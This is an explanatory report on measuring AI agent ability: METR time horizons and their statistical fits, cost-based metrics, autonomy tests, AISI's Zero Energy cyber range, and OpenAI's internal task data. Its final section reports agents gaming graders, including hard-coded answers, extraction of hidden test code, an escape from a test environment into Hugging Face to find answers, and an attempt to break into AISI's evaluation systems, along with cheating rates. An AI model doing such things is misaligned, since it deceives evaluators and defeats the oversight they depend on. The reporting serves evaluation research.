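$$h_p=H\cdot 2^{-\ln\left(\frac{p}{1-p}\right)/\beta}.$$

For an 80 per cent success rate, $\ln 4/0.6$ is 2.31, so the horizon is four hours halved 2.31 times, or about 48 minutes. That is a fifth of the 50 per cent horizon, roughly the ratio Kwa and colleagues found for real models. For 99 per cent, the formula gives 71 seconds. METR doesn't publish 99 per cent horizons, because measuring them would take many more very short tasks and a few broken ones could ruin the result.

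In *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results*, a March 2026 note for METR, Alexander Barry sets out how the fit works. Let $y_i$ be the share of runs on task $i$ that succeeded and $P_i$ the chance that the curve predicts. METR chooses $H$ and $\beta$ to maximise

$$\sum_i \frac{1}{\sqrt{n_i}}\bigl[y_i\ln P_i+(1-y_i)\ln(1-P_i)\bigr],$$

where $n_i$ is the number of tasks in the same family, such as crossword puzzles of different sizes. A family of 16 similar tasks then counts as much as four unrelated ones.

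A 50 per cent horizon describes average success across tasks of that length, and a model may pass some of them every time and fail others every time. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. Of the tasks lasting 90 minutes to 3 hours, it always passed about a third, always failed another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found the same pattern across 26 AI systems. If each run succeeded independently at the rate a fitted curve predicts, a system's repeated runs on a task would all pass or all fail in about 60 per cent of cases. The actual figure was 83 per cent. Retrying a failed task therefore helps less than the horizon suggests.

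The human times come from people who are skilled but new to the project. On a small set of tasks from METR's own code, Kwa and colleagues found that contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the regular maintainers, so a task that takes a contractor four hours would take a maintainer between 13 and 48 minutes. The horizon is therefore closer to the time a new hire would need than to the time needed by someone who already knows the code.

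### Where the harness and the budget come in

Before the main test, METR uses the development tasks to choose among harnesses such as ReAct, Triframe, Claude Code and Codex, and to find and fix spurious failures. The published time horizon therefore measures the model together with the best set-up METR found in the time available.

METR saw this effect directly when it replaced its own evaluation software, Vivaria, with AISI's Inspect. On the original tasks, GPT-4o's horizon fell from 9.2 minutes to 6.0, and o3's fell from 94 to 78. Claude Sonnet 4.5's rose from 122 minutes to 164. The drop in task scores was statistically significant for GPT-4o and o3, but on a newer set of tasks o3's horizon was almost the same in both (116 and 119 minutes). These differences are small compared with the other uncertainties in the measure.

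Every run also has a token and time limit. Kwa and colleagues wrote that their limits were high enough for success rates to reach a plateau, and METR now checks after the runs whether the model had enough tokens. This check can matter a lot, since larger budgets lengthened horizons several times over on AISI's cyber tasks, though they made almost no difference when METR gave Claude Code more tokens. Evaluators need to repeat the check for each model, because a limit that was more than enough for last year's models may cut newer ones short.

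Finally, reviewers look for runs that cheated and re-score them, which can change the horizon too.

### Time Horizon 1.1 and the 16-hour limit

The original suite had 170 tasks. Sixty-six were tasks that take a person between 1 and 30 seconds, such as picking out which of four files is a shell script. Another 97 came from HCAST, a collection of software tasks that take between a minute and about 30 hours, and the remaining seven were machine learning research problems of eight hours each. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, one of the best models in March 2025, had a 50 per cent horizon of around 50 minutes. The best models' horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019.

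METR replaced the suite in January 2026. *Time Horizon 1.1* describes the new version, which added 73 tasks, removed 15 and revised 53, bringing the total to 228. The number of tasks of eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31. The table shows how this changed some of the estimates, which are given in minutes with 95 per cent intervals in brackets.

| Model | Original suite | Time Horizon 1.1 | Change |
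|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (version 1106) | 8.5 (4.0–16.1) | 3.6 (1.6–7.5) | −57% |
| o3 | 94 (48–165) | 121 (74–201) | +29% |
| GPT-5 | 138 (68–281) | 214 (117–480) | +55% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 (110–1,268) | 320 (170–729) | +11% |

The models were the same, so nearly all of these changes come from the tasks and from chance. The estimates fell for older models and rose for newer ones, which made the trend steeper. For models released since 2023, the doubling time fell from 165 days to 131. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different spread of difficulty, and says it had no rigid rule for selecting them.

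Individual time-horizon values rest on very few tasks. *How to game the METR plot* (2025) points out that the original data had only 14 tasks between one and four hours, the range the best models of 2025 had reached. The topics were public, so a developer could raise its model's measured horizon by training on similar problems, perhaps without meaning to. Human completion times for the longer tasks are also uncertain, because METR had timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more and had to estimate the rest.

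By March 2026 the leading model, Claude Opus 4.6, had a horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95 per cent interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra (2026), who works at METR, reports these figures in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* but says she doesn't take the 12 hours literally. In May METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart, with a notice that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with this suite.

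No task in the suite is longer than 30 hours, so when a model passes most of the long tasks there is little data near the 50 per cent point, and the estimated horizon depends on the slope of the fitted curve, $\beta$. If a model succeeds on 77 per cent of four-hour tasks, its horizon is 32 hours with $\beta=0.4$, 16 hours with $\beta=0.6$ and 10 hours with $\beta=0.9$. A handful of results on much shorter tasks can determine which slope is fitted. METR's November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), used far longer tasks and put the best models' horizons at about a work week, according to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026).

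### What the reanalyses found

Barry's note followed the discovery that METR's fitting software had mistakenly applied a penalty that made every curve slightly too shallow. Removing the penalty lowered recent models' 50 per cent horizons by up to 20 per cent. Barry then tried other reasonable ways of doing the calculation, and the table shows their effect on recent models.

| Source of uncertainty | Effect on the 50% horizon | Effect on the 80% horizon |
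|---|---|---|
| A different shape of curve | Up to 35% lower | Up to 100% higher |
| Leaving out the public tasks | Usually within 10%, but 40% lower for Opus 4.6 | Mostly lower |
| Errors in the human times | Perhaps 30% lower (anything from 0 to 60% is possible) | Perhaps 20% higher (0 to 50%) |

Barry thinks the choice of tasks matters more than any of these. It often changes the result by a factor of two in either direction, a range METR's published intervals already include.

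In one test, he changed the data so that Opus 4.6 passed every task shorter than 15 minutes, which is strictly better than it really did. Its 50 per cent horizon nevertheless dropped from 12 hours to 9, while its 80 per cent horizon almost doubled, to just over two hours. The logistic curve predicts near-certain success on very short tasks, so a failure there counts heavily. If the curve gives a 99.9 per cent chance of success, a failure adds $\ln 0.001=-6.9$ to the quantity that the fit maximises, compared with $-2.3$ if the curve gives 90 per cent. Failures on short tasks therefore make the fitted curve shallower, so it takes longer to fall to 50 per cent. Removing them made the curve steeper, which lowered the 50 per cent horizon and raised the 80 per cent one.

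The 80 per cent horizon is read from the fitted curve rather than measured separately. The curve has only two adjustable numbers, so better results on the hardest tasks can lower the 80 per cent horizon (METR, 2026).

The human times are also noisy. Barry estimates that 80% of individual attempts fall within a factor of about three of a task's true length, and 80% of expert estimates within a factor of four. This noise inflates the horizons of frontier models, because tasks that appear extremely long are often ones whose recorded times were too high by chance. When he corrected for this, his estimates of Opus 4.6's horizon ranged from 6 hours 49 minutes to 7 hours 51 minutes across four different curves. The correction relies on extrapolation, and he warns against reading much into the exact numbers.

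*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 29 November 2026) included the uncertainty in human times in the final results, which widened the intervals for individual horizons by 14 per cent. Counting the people who tried a task and failed raised the horizons by 28 to 47 per cent, presumably because METR's average leaves out many of the people who would have needed longest. Barry's adjustment lowers the horizons, so it isn't clear whether the published values are too high or too low. If the human times are all wrong by as much as one person typically differs from another, the horizons change by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

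Yet doubling times moved by less than 10 per cent in every version of this analysis. There is a simple reason. If every horizon is wrong by the same factor $c$, then

$$\log_2(cH)=\log_2 c+\log_2 H,$$

and the whole line shifts up or down without changing its slope. A factor of 2.3 is 1.2 doublings, so at 131 days per doubling it changes the date at which models reach a given horizon by about five months. The slope would change only if the error grew or shrank with the length of the task. ErnestScribbler identifies one way this could happen, which is that METR may have given harder tasks to more able people, and has asked METR for the data needed to check.

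Nguyen and Fithian tested another assumption, that each doubling of human time makes a task harder for an AI by the same amount. They replaced $\log_2 h$ in the formula with a flexible function $f(\log_2 h)$ and estimated its shape from the data. Across METR's 228 tasks, $f$ is close to a straight line except between 2 and 30 minutes, where it is almost flat. A 30-minute task in this suite is hardly more difficult for an AI than a 3-minute one. Going from a 3-minute to a 30-minute horizon was therefore a much smaller achievement than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases on METR's chart.

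Their models predicted results on unseen task families better than the straight-line version on all twelve scores. Most of the improvement was for systems with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, and for some of these the new estimate fell outside METR's interval. For the strongest systems the curves nearly coincide, so the criticism mainly affects estimates from the GPT-4 period rather than current ones. Nobody knows whether $f$ stays straight for tasks longer than a day, and another flat stretch there would make progress look faster than it is.

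In *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, Jonas Moss makes the much stronger claim that the 80 per cent horizons are about ten times too long because METR ignores how much tasks of the same length vary in difficulty. This is hard to reconcile with the other work. METR fits its curve to success rates across all the tasks, so the variation already makes the curve shallower. One of Nguyen and Fithian's models includes the variation explicitly, and for the strongest systems it gives nearly the same curve as the simple fit. Moss agrees that even a tenfold error would shift forecasts by no more than about a year.

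The exponential growth is well supported, and none of these critics has overturned it. The exact rate is less certain, because the doubling time depends on the tasks and the starting year (131 days since 2023, but 89 since 2024). Agreement between METR's two suites is weaker evidence than it looks, since they share 155 tasks, as *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026) notes. Better support comes from SWE-bench Verified, where Kwa and colleagues found exponential growth with an even shorter doubling time. Estimates for individual models are much less certain than the trend. The estimate for Opus 4.6 is 12 hours, but the true value could be anywhere from about 5 to 66, so it can't support a rule that takes effect at, say, 10 hours.

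### Measures that include cost

Two agents can have the same time horizon even if one costs fifty times as much to run. METR's July 2026 survey of capability metrics, *metrics of model ability*, starts from a curve $s_A(x)$, the score that an agent reaches when it spends $x$ dollars, and a matching curve $s_H(x)$ for people. The usual benchmark score is a single point on the agent's curve. Suppose two agents have these success rates:

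| Spending per attempt | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| $1 | 30% | 20% |
| $10 | 40% | 50% |
| $100 | 42% | 70% |

When the cost is fixed, A scores higher at $1 and B scores higher at $10 or more. An evaluator can instead fix the score and compare costs. A reaches a score of 30 per cent at a lower cost than B, but only B reaches 50 per cent at any of these prices. Fixing the score helps track how fast a known ability is getting cheaper, but it doesn't work for an ability that no model has yet.

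An evaluator can also compare agents by cost per success, which Irregular proposed for choosing a budget. A's lowest cost per success is $1/0.3=\$3.33$ and B's is $5, so A is cheaper for anyone who can check the answers and retry. The calculation assumes that each retry has the same independent chance of success, which METR's own data contradict. If an agent always solves one task and never solves another, at $2 per attempt, the average cost is $4 per success, but the agent will never solve the second task, however much is spent. Erol and colleagues, whose version METR describes, avoid this by calculating the cost per success for each problem separately, then choosing the cheapest option for that problem, which may be a human expert.

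None of these figures includes the time someone spends checking the agent's work and redoing the tasks it failed. For GDPval, a benchmark of economically valuable work, Patwardhan and colleagues added the cost of expert review and rework to the cost of running the model.

When scores keep improving with more spending, recording only a pass or fail loses much of the information. The survey suggests measuring how much a person would have to spend to match the agent's score, $s_H^{-1}(s_A(x))$. If an agent's program runs as fast as one that people typically produce after six hours, the agent's result on that task is six hours. This requires human scores after many lengths of time, which are expensive to collect.

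The expenditure horizon goes further and gives both sides the same budget:

$$\sup\{x\ge 0: s_A(x)\ge s_H(x)\}.$$

One measure of capability is the largest budget at which an agent still does at least as well as a person given the same budget. It suits tasks where agents make quick gains and then slow down, while people start slowly and keep improving. Suppose that with a budget of $x$ dollars, the agent scores $\sqrt{x}$ and the person scores $x/100$. With \$100, the agent scores 10 and the person 1. With \$10,000, both score 100, and above that the person scores higher, so the agent's capability is measured as \$10,000.

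The result is unstable if the two curves have similar slopes. In this example, raising the agent's score by 10 per cent at every budget moves the expenditure horizon from $10,000 to $12,100. If the person's score instead grows as $x^{0.6}$, with the curves still crossing at $10,000 initially, the same improvement moves the horizon to about $26,000. If the agent scores higher than the person at every budget, the curves do not cross.

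Cunningham, Shetty and colleagues introduced the measure in July 2026 and applied it to NanoGPT, a compact program that trains a small language model and that both agents and people can try to improve. To draw the agents' curves, the researchers had to validate intermediate results from the runs again. METR recommends counting the cost of experiments as spending, along with tokens and wages. This matters in work like this because each experiment can mean another training run.

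An expenditure horizon also depends on prices. If the agent's costs halved in the example above, its score for a given budget would become $\sqrt{2x}$ and its horizon would double to $20,000, even though its weights and harness were the same. The doubled horizon is the right measure for a company deciding whom to pay for the work. For tracking what models can do, however, an expenditure horizon mixes changes in ability with changes in price, unlike a time horizon.

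## Does a high score show that an agent can work on its own?

A time horizon measures how long tasks would take a human expert, so an agent with a horizon of one work week has usually not worked unattended for a week. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. METR says on its page of estimates that this is largely because agents take fewer actions. They often write a program in one go and need to look up fewer things. METR also doesn't count a long stretch of routine work as a long task. It would treat a thousand separate one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, since many people or model calls could split the work.

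METR's tasks also leave out much of what makes unsupervised work hard. They are self-contained and well specified, and software can check the results. Most jobs involve other people and knowledge of earlier work, and often no program can score the outcome. Kwa and colleagues found that agents did much worse on less structured, "messier" tasks. In a note for METR, one of the time-horizon paper's main authors estimated that horizons for visual computer use are 40 to 100 times shorter than those for software. The author also points out that no task in the suite involves repeated exchanges with a person, so a three-year horizon would not show whether an agent could do a three-year project alone or only with regular feedback from a manager.

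### The parts of autonomy

Working alone takes several abilities, and an evaluator can test them separately.

| Ability | A direct test | What most benchmarks do |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing goals and next steps | Give the agent a broad aim and have experts judge what it decides to pursue | Supply the goal and the measure of success |
| Noticing failure without being told | Plant a mistake that produces no error message | Often let the agent run tests that reveal mistakes |
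| Recovering | Break a tool or delete a file partway through | Leave such failures to chance |
| Knowing when to stop or ask | Include impossible tasks and tasks with missing information, and have someone available to answer | Provide complete tasks and nobody to ask |
| Obtaining resources | Start the agent with too little access, data or computing power | Supply everything at the start |

A benchmark can miss large differences in these abilities. Suppose 20 out of 100 assignments lack a fact that only the user knows. One agent asks for it in exactly those 20 cases, and another guesses every time. If they are equally good at the other 80, a benchmark made up only of tasks that include all the necessary information will give them the same score, although the agent that asks is much safer to leave unsupervised.

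Some existing tests cover parts of the table. Irregular's CyScenarioBench, for example, requires an agent to carry out a whole cyberattack, including planning, adapting and recovering from failures. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports an average success rate of 59 per cent for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, compared with 27 per cent for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. The score doesn't separate recovery from the other skills, so an agent could have improved mainly by making fewer mistakes rather than by recovering from them better.

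An evaluation published in June (METR, 2026) gives more direct evidence of weakness in choosing what to aim for. METR tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks. The model solved some that no public model METR had evaluated had solved before, though it occasionally misread subtle instructions. On a separate, more open-ended research task, it made poor choices about which measures of success to focus on and which information to prioritise. A task that supplied the measure of success would not have revealed this problem. METR concluded that Mythos 5 was probably unable to fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks.

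### METR's November 2026 update

By then the best models were solving most of METR's long tasks. On 20 November, Kinniment and colleagues published results from a new suite that combines much longer tasks with open-ended ones that require judgment.

Horizons kept growing on the tasks with checkable answers. GPT-6 Astra was among the models that reached a horizon of about a work week, and Faisal gives the doubling time as roughly 3.6 months (around 110 days), or about tenfold growth a year. That is between the two doubling times METR had found with its previous suite, 131 days for models released since 2023 and 89 days for those released since 2024, so it isn't clear evidence that growth has sped up or slowed down.

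Most of the human times in the new suite are estimates. If METR overestimated the times for the longest tasks by a factor of two but got the shorter ones right, the newest models would appear one doubling, or 3.6 months, further along than they are. An error of that size wouldn't change the overall picture, but it could noticeably distort a trend measured over a single year.

The results were weaker on tasks without fast, clear feedback. In one such task, models designed evaluations of AI systems for METR to use in its research, and METR's staff scored the designs. In another, models rated philosophical arguments and did worse than people. METR had already used a collection of conceptual arguments in its September tests of Claude Opus 5.5. METR (2026) describes that work and a contest to speed up the training of a small language model.

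Press accounts of the evaluation-design task are hard to reconcile. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises coverage by MIT Technology Review, reports that METR's staff considered none of the designs useful. It also says that Opus 5.5 reached a level METR calls "borderline above the bar", up from "clearly below the bar" for models a year earlier. Faisal repeats both points, but the article's summary states that no model cleared the bar on work requiring judgment. One possible explanation is that a design can be borderline acceptable by METR's scoring standard and still not be worth using. If so, the models have improved a good deal in a year but have not yet produced a design METR would use.

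There are too few judgment tasks to estimate a growth rate like the one for software. Matt Putz, one of the update's contributors, expects trends on hard-to-verify tasks to remain difficult to establish. In the same month, METR (2026) reported a similar contrast for a newer model, Claude Mythos 5.2. It judged the model a substantial step above Fable 5.1 on verifiable tasks, mainly because of its results in the speed contest and information from Anthropic, but thought it unlikely that the model could fully automate AI research. Anthropic had a chance to edit that text before METR approved it.

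### An attack with no planted route

On 1 December, AISI published results that seem to show much greater independence. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) describes Zero Energy, a simulated company network that tests whether a model can find and exploit a way in by itself. Unlike AISI's earlier ranges, Zero Energy has no weak path built in for the agent to discover. The security firm SpecterOps helped build it, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design.

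GPT-6.2 Astra broke into the network in all 12 of its runs, and GPT-6 Astra did so in all 11 runs that finished. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. Constantin (2026) gives the median times and costs in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*.

| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 that finished | 42.6 hours | $429 |
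| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | n/a | n/a |

These are running times, so the agents worked for many hours without help. They formed hypotheses, ran experiments, and built or repaired their own tools, which AISI had not seen in its ranges before. The test therefore required most of the abilities in the table above. The agents had to choose their next steps, recover from failures and gain access they didn't start with, but they did not have to choose the goal or decide whether anyone should pursue it.

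Several features of the test made success easier. AISI had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, so the results don't show what users of the public versions could do. A misconfiguration gave the agents more access at the start than AISI had intended. Nobody was defending the network either, so the agents could take suspicious actions through trial and error without being caught. If each suspicious action had a 1 per cent chance of alerting a defender, an agent that took 200 of them would stay unnoticed only 13 per cent of the time. AISI notes that its ranges have also lacked penalties for setting off alerts.

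The number of runs is also small. Twelve successes out of twelve are compatible, at the 95 per cent confidence level, with a true success rate as low as 78 per cent on that network. The rate on a different network could be higher or lower. The result is still impressive, because AISI had spent five months building the range and its chief executive said the institute had expected it to remain challenging for much longer.

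### Do clear signals explain the contrast?

A model that can break into a hardened network may still fail to design a useful evaluation. One explanation is that the agent gets quick feedback during an attack, when it can often test an idea, such as a password, within seconds. Researchers find out whether a new evaluation is useful only when they try to use it, after the agent's run has ended.

Clear signals also help during training, because reinforcement learning needs a reward. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found that progress sped up on three measures concentrated in programming and mathematics. Developers have deliberately targeted those subjects, and software can check the answers. Epoch AI cautions that progress may not have sped up in the same way on tasks whose answers are harder to verify.

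But feedback can't be the whole explanation. Irregular's FrontierCyber asks agents to find unknown weaknesses in real software and hardware, with a concrete security objective for each challenge. GPT-6 Astra succeeded on 63 per cent of the easy challenges, 30 per cent of the medium ones and 39 per cent of the hard ones, and it solved none of the "elite" ones. A clear goal doesn't make a task easy. (The model did better on hard challenges than on medium ones, so Irregular's labels are not a precise guide to difficulty for AI either.)

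A fairer test keeps the tasks the same and changes only the feedback. In McFadyen and colleagues' experiment, oracle feedback helped a lot on Humanity's Last Exam, where the agents had no tools, but it made no clear difference on Terminal-Bench or FrontierMath, where they could already run code to check some of their work.

This suggests that an outside verdict helps most when the agent can't get similar information itself. It also fits the contrast between Zero Energy and evaluation design reasonably well, but the two differ in many other ways, including how much relevant material the models saw in training and how much an outsider would need to know about METR's research. The size of the gap between them therefore doesn't measure how much feedback matters.

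### Research tasks inside OpenAI

Benchmarks use tasks that someone chose for testing. Data from real work can show how agents do on the jobs people actually give them. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), a report published on 18 November, estimates how often coding agents completed the company's research tasks without human intervention. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives these figures:

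| Type of task | March | October |
|---|---|---|
| Would take a person 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| Would take a person 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

Success also varied with the type of work, from 79 per cent for monitoring training runs to 25 per cent for writing the code that runs finished models and serves them to users. The low figure is further evidence against an explanation based only on feedback, because software can measure whether serving code works and how fast it is. The need to fit such code into large existing systems may be a bigger obstacle than a lack of clear feedback.

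The results can be roughly compared with METR's horizons by fitting METR's logistic curve to the two time bands, with each band placed at its geometric midpoint (2.8 and 5.7 hours). The 50 per cent horizon then rises from about 51 minutes in March to 2 hours 13 minutes in October, doubling about every five months. The 80 per cent horizon rises only from 13 minutes to 16. A reader who saw only the 80 per cent figure would conclude that agents had barely improved, even though their success rate on the shorter tasks had doubled.

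Naam (2026) argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that METR's chart gives a badly misleading picture of real work. The 80 per cent horizons extrapolated from METR's data are 33 times as long as those from OpenAI's internal data and 41 times as long as those from Google's. Critics reply that Epoch AI's capability index, which Naam used for the extrapolation, may be unsuitable, that Anthropic's models may be far ahead of the others, and that some real tasks are impossible.

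The objection about impossible tasks is especially important at 80 per cent. If 15 per cent of assignments are impossible as written, an agent has to complete 94 per cent of the others to reach 80 per cent overall. The curve can also lower the horizon when agents do better. In the rough calculation above, raising the October figure for the longer tasks from 35 to 38 per cent would reduce the 80 per cent horizon from 16 minutes to less than 7. Barry found the same perverse effect in METR's data.

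METR also times people who are new to a project, while OpenAI's estimates may be for researchers who already know the code. If the 5-to-18-fold difference that Kwa and colleagues found applies here, a three-hour task at OpenAI might take a newcomer 15 to 54 hours. A work-week horizon on METR's scale could then be consistent with a horizon of a few hours at OpenAI. Naam is right that the chart shouldn't be read as the length of job a company can hand over, but the large ratios don't show that METR mismeasured its tasks.

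OpenAI's data still show that people do much of the work the agents' success depends on. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that OpenAI says humans are still central to AI development. An earlier OpenAI report, *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (2026), announced in September that the company had reached its goal of an automated "research intern". It defined this as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set the priorities and judged which ideas and results to pursue. The definition doesn't specify a success rate, so an agent can meet it and still fail most of the four-to-eight-hour tasks it receives.

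Comparable public evidence from Anthropic is scarcer. The company gave METR extensive access for the *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR adds that much of this evidence had more than one plausible interpretation, so publishing it might not have settled the question.

### What automatic grading misses

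A program that passes an automatic check may still not be usable. METR reports that agents perform substantially worse when people judge the whole result than when software scores it. *AI time horizons double every seven months METR study shows* (2026) gives an example from SWE-bench, where maintainers rejected about half of the solutions that had passed the tests. They objected to the quality of the code and to changes that broke a project's conventions.

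Counting maintainers' rejections can greatly reduce an agent's time horizon, the task length at which it succeeds 50 per cent of the time. Suppose an agent passes the tests on 77 per cent of one-hour tasks and 50 per cent of four-hour tasks, and maintainers reject half of the passing solutions at every task length. The agent then produces acceptable work on about 38 per cent of the one-hour tasks and 25 per cent of the four-hour tasks. Its success rate cannot exceed 50 per cent at any task length, so the agent has a four-hour horizon under automatic grading but none by the maintainers' standard.

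That example is harsher than most real situations. Maintainers also reject people's work, so a fair comparison needs their rejection rate for human solutions. An agent might quickly make its code usable if it received the maintainers' comments, but a person would still have had to review the code and explain what was wrong. Automatic grading can therefore be a reasonable measure of whether an agent can write a working solution, but overstate how often it can deliver one without help.

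### How often people step in

The number of interventions is an imperfect measure of autonomy because it also depends on how people choose to supervise. Anthropic's study of Claude Code found that new users interrupted the agent in about 5 per cent of turns and experienced users in about 9 per cent, although the experienced users' agents were no less capable. Experienced users more often let the agent proceed without approving each action and stepped in when they saw something going wrong, so an interruption can be a sign of greater trust.

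The same study reported that, among Anthropic's own staff, average interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025. Over that period, Claude Code's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. This is better evidence of growing autonomy, because the agent succeeded more often with fewer interventions. It doesn't show how much human work remained, because the interventions may have become longer. The total time spent intervening per session would have fallen only if the average intervention grew by less than 64 per cent.

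The METR note warns that an agent that needs help half as often may fail in more complicated ways, and each failure may take more work to fix. Suppose a person used to step in four times for five minutes each and now steps in twice for 12 minutes each. The number of interventions has halved, but the total time has gone up from 20 minutes to 24.

Checking an agent's work takes time even when the work is correct. Suppose a job would take a researcher three hours, and the researcher redoes it from the beginning whenever the agent fails. Giving the job to the agent saves, on average, three hours multiplied by the success rate, minus the time needed to check the result.

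| Agent's success rate | Saved if checking takes 30 minutes | Saved if checking takes 60 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 15 minutes | −15 minutes |
| 46% | 53 minutes | 23 minutes |
| 79% | 112 minutes | 82 minutes |

This leaves out the time spent writing instructions and assumes that the researcher catches every failure. If a missed failure would be expensive and hard to detect, the METR note suggests that an agent might need to succeed more than 98 per cent of the time to be worth using. A company that wants to know how well its agents work alone should record the minutes people spend instructing, checking and correcting them for each acceptable result. Neither a time horizon nor a count of interruptions measures that time.

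### Can agents supply their own feedback?

Agents can increasingly build their own tests, so tasks that come with clear feedback might lose their advantage. An agent asked to make a program more reliable could simulate thousands of users, look for crashes and use the results to guide its work. The behaviour AISI saw in Zero Energy supports this argument. Nobody had given the agents a route or a list of intermediate goals, so they devised experiments to test each idea.

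In those experiments, however, the agent was looking for facts that didn't depend on its beliefs, such as whether a computer on the network had a particular weakness. Experiments by Chen, Tao and colleagues showed that tests are much less dependable when a model writes both the tests and the expected answers. Current models write better tests, but an agent can still build the same misunderstanding into both its solution and its tests.

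METR's evaluation-design task tests the argument almost directly, because a model has to create a useful measure where none exists. The change from "clearly below the bar" to "borderline above the bar" in a year suggests that models are getting better at this. But METR's staff still found none of the designs useful, and Mythos 5 had trouble choosing suitable measures even for its own research. Agents will probably become independent first on work where they can check their ideas against a computer, a simulation or a physical instrument. When the hard part is deciding what counts as a good result, someone still has to judge whether the agent's test measures the right thing.

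## Can an agent pass the test without doing the task?

Automatic graders check for particular signs of success, such as passing a set of tests. An agent can sometimes produce those signs without doing the work the evaluator intended. Researchers call this reward hacking, or cheating if the agent also breaks the task's rules.

The loop makes the problem worse because it lets an agent learn about the grader as well as the task. An agent that can read nearby files, run the tests and see a score can keep changing its work until the score rises. The score may rise because the solution improved or because the agent found a better way to satisfy the grader. Longer runs also give the agent more chances to find a flaw in the grader. If each step has an independent 0.1 per cent chance of turning up a usable flaw, the chance of finding at least one over 300 steps is 26 per cent.

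One flaw can make a seemingly dependable verifier unreliable. Suppose an agent is right 5 per cent of the time and the verifier accepts 1 per cent of wrong answers. By the false-acceptance formula, 84 per cent of accepted answers are correct. If the agent then finds a way to get 20 per cent of its wrong answers accepted, only 21 per cent of accepted answers are correct. Reinforcement learning can make this worse, because a flawed grader that rewards a shortcut during training makes the agent more likely to take similar shortcuts in later tests.

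### Four sources of false passes

The mildest way to pass without doing the task is overfitting to visible tests, where the agent's code gives the right output for the inputs it has seen and fails on others. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, published in July 2026, lists hard-coded answers to programming tasks among the behaviours that other researchers had already documented. An agent can also overfit less blatantly, by making small changes until ten tests pass and ending up with code that works for little else.

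An agent can also exploit a flaw in the grader. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, the model obtained information about the hidden tests in one task and extracted hidden code that revealed the expected answer in another.

An agent with web access may find the answer online, as happened in most of the DeepSeek and Qwen attempts in Liu and Han's early runs. Searching for solutions was also common in AISI's cyber tests. In July 2026, a group of OpenAI's agents escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models and datasets, while looking for the answers to a cybersecurity evaluation, according to InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026). Programmers look things up all the time, so searching isn't cheating unless the rules forbid it, but copying a published answer doesn't show that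 the agent could solve a new problem.

Finally, an evaluator can accidentally do part of the agent's work when setting up the environment, such as by leaving a solution in a folder. The extra starting access in AISI's December cyber range was a mistake of this kind. Even if the agent followed every rule, its score is too high.

A task can also be impossible by mistake. AISI once misconfigured a cyber task, which left it with no honest solution, and the agent ran code on an outside service to try to get into AISI's evaluation systems. The attempt triggered a security alert but did no damage.

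### How often agents cheat

METR's *Progress Report* (2025) mentions "many cases" of cheating by GPT-5, which METR detected by automatically monitoring the model's reasoning, but gives no rate. METR published counts for a later OpenAI model, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. AISI charted cheating rates for five models, and The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (2026) gives the numbers.

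| Evaluator | What it counted | Model | Runs | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR | Passes by cheating, confirmed by people | GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | 385 | 3.6% |
| AISI | Attempts to cheat, found by a monitoring model | GPT-5.4 | 475 | 14.1% |
| AISI | Same | GPT-5.6 Sol | 475 | 12.6% |
| AISI | Same | GPT-5.5 | 475 | 11.4% |
| AISI | Same | Claude Opus 4.7 | 475 | 9.1% |
| AISI | Same | Claude Mythos Preview | 475 | 7.8% |

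METR's rate is not comparable with AISI's because AISI included failed attempts. AISI warns that its monitor may have missed some cases, so the true rates could be higher. The gap between GPT-5.4 and Mythos Preview is hard to attribute to chance (67 runs against 37), but there are too few runs to rank the three OpenAI models. AISI found no clear relationship between how capable a model is and how often it cheats, and thinks the way developers train each model has a large influence.

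Some newer models cheated much less often in a test that the AI safety company Gray Swan published in December. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes the test as having 25 scenarios in 11 environments, with each variant repeated five times. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated 0.8 per cent of the time and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash 62.8 per cent. InternetUA reports 4.1 per cent for both Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5.

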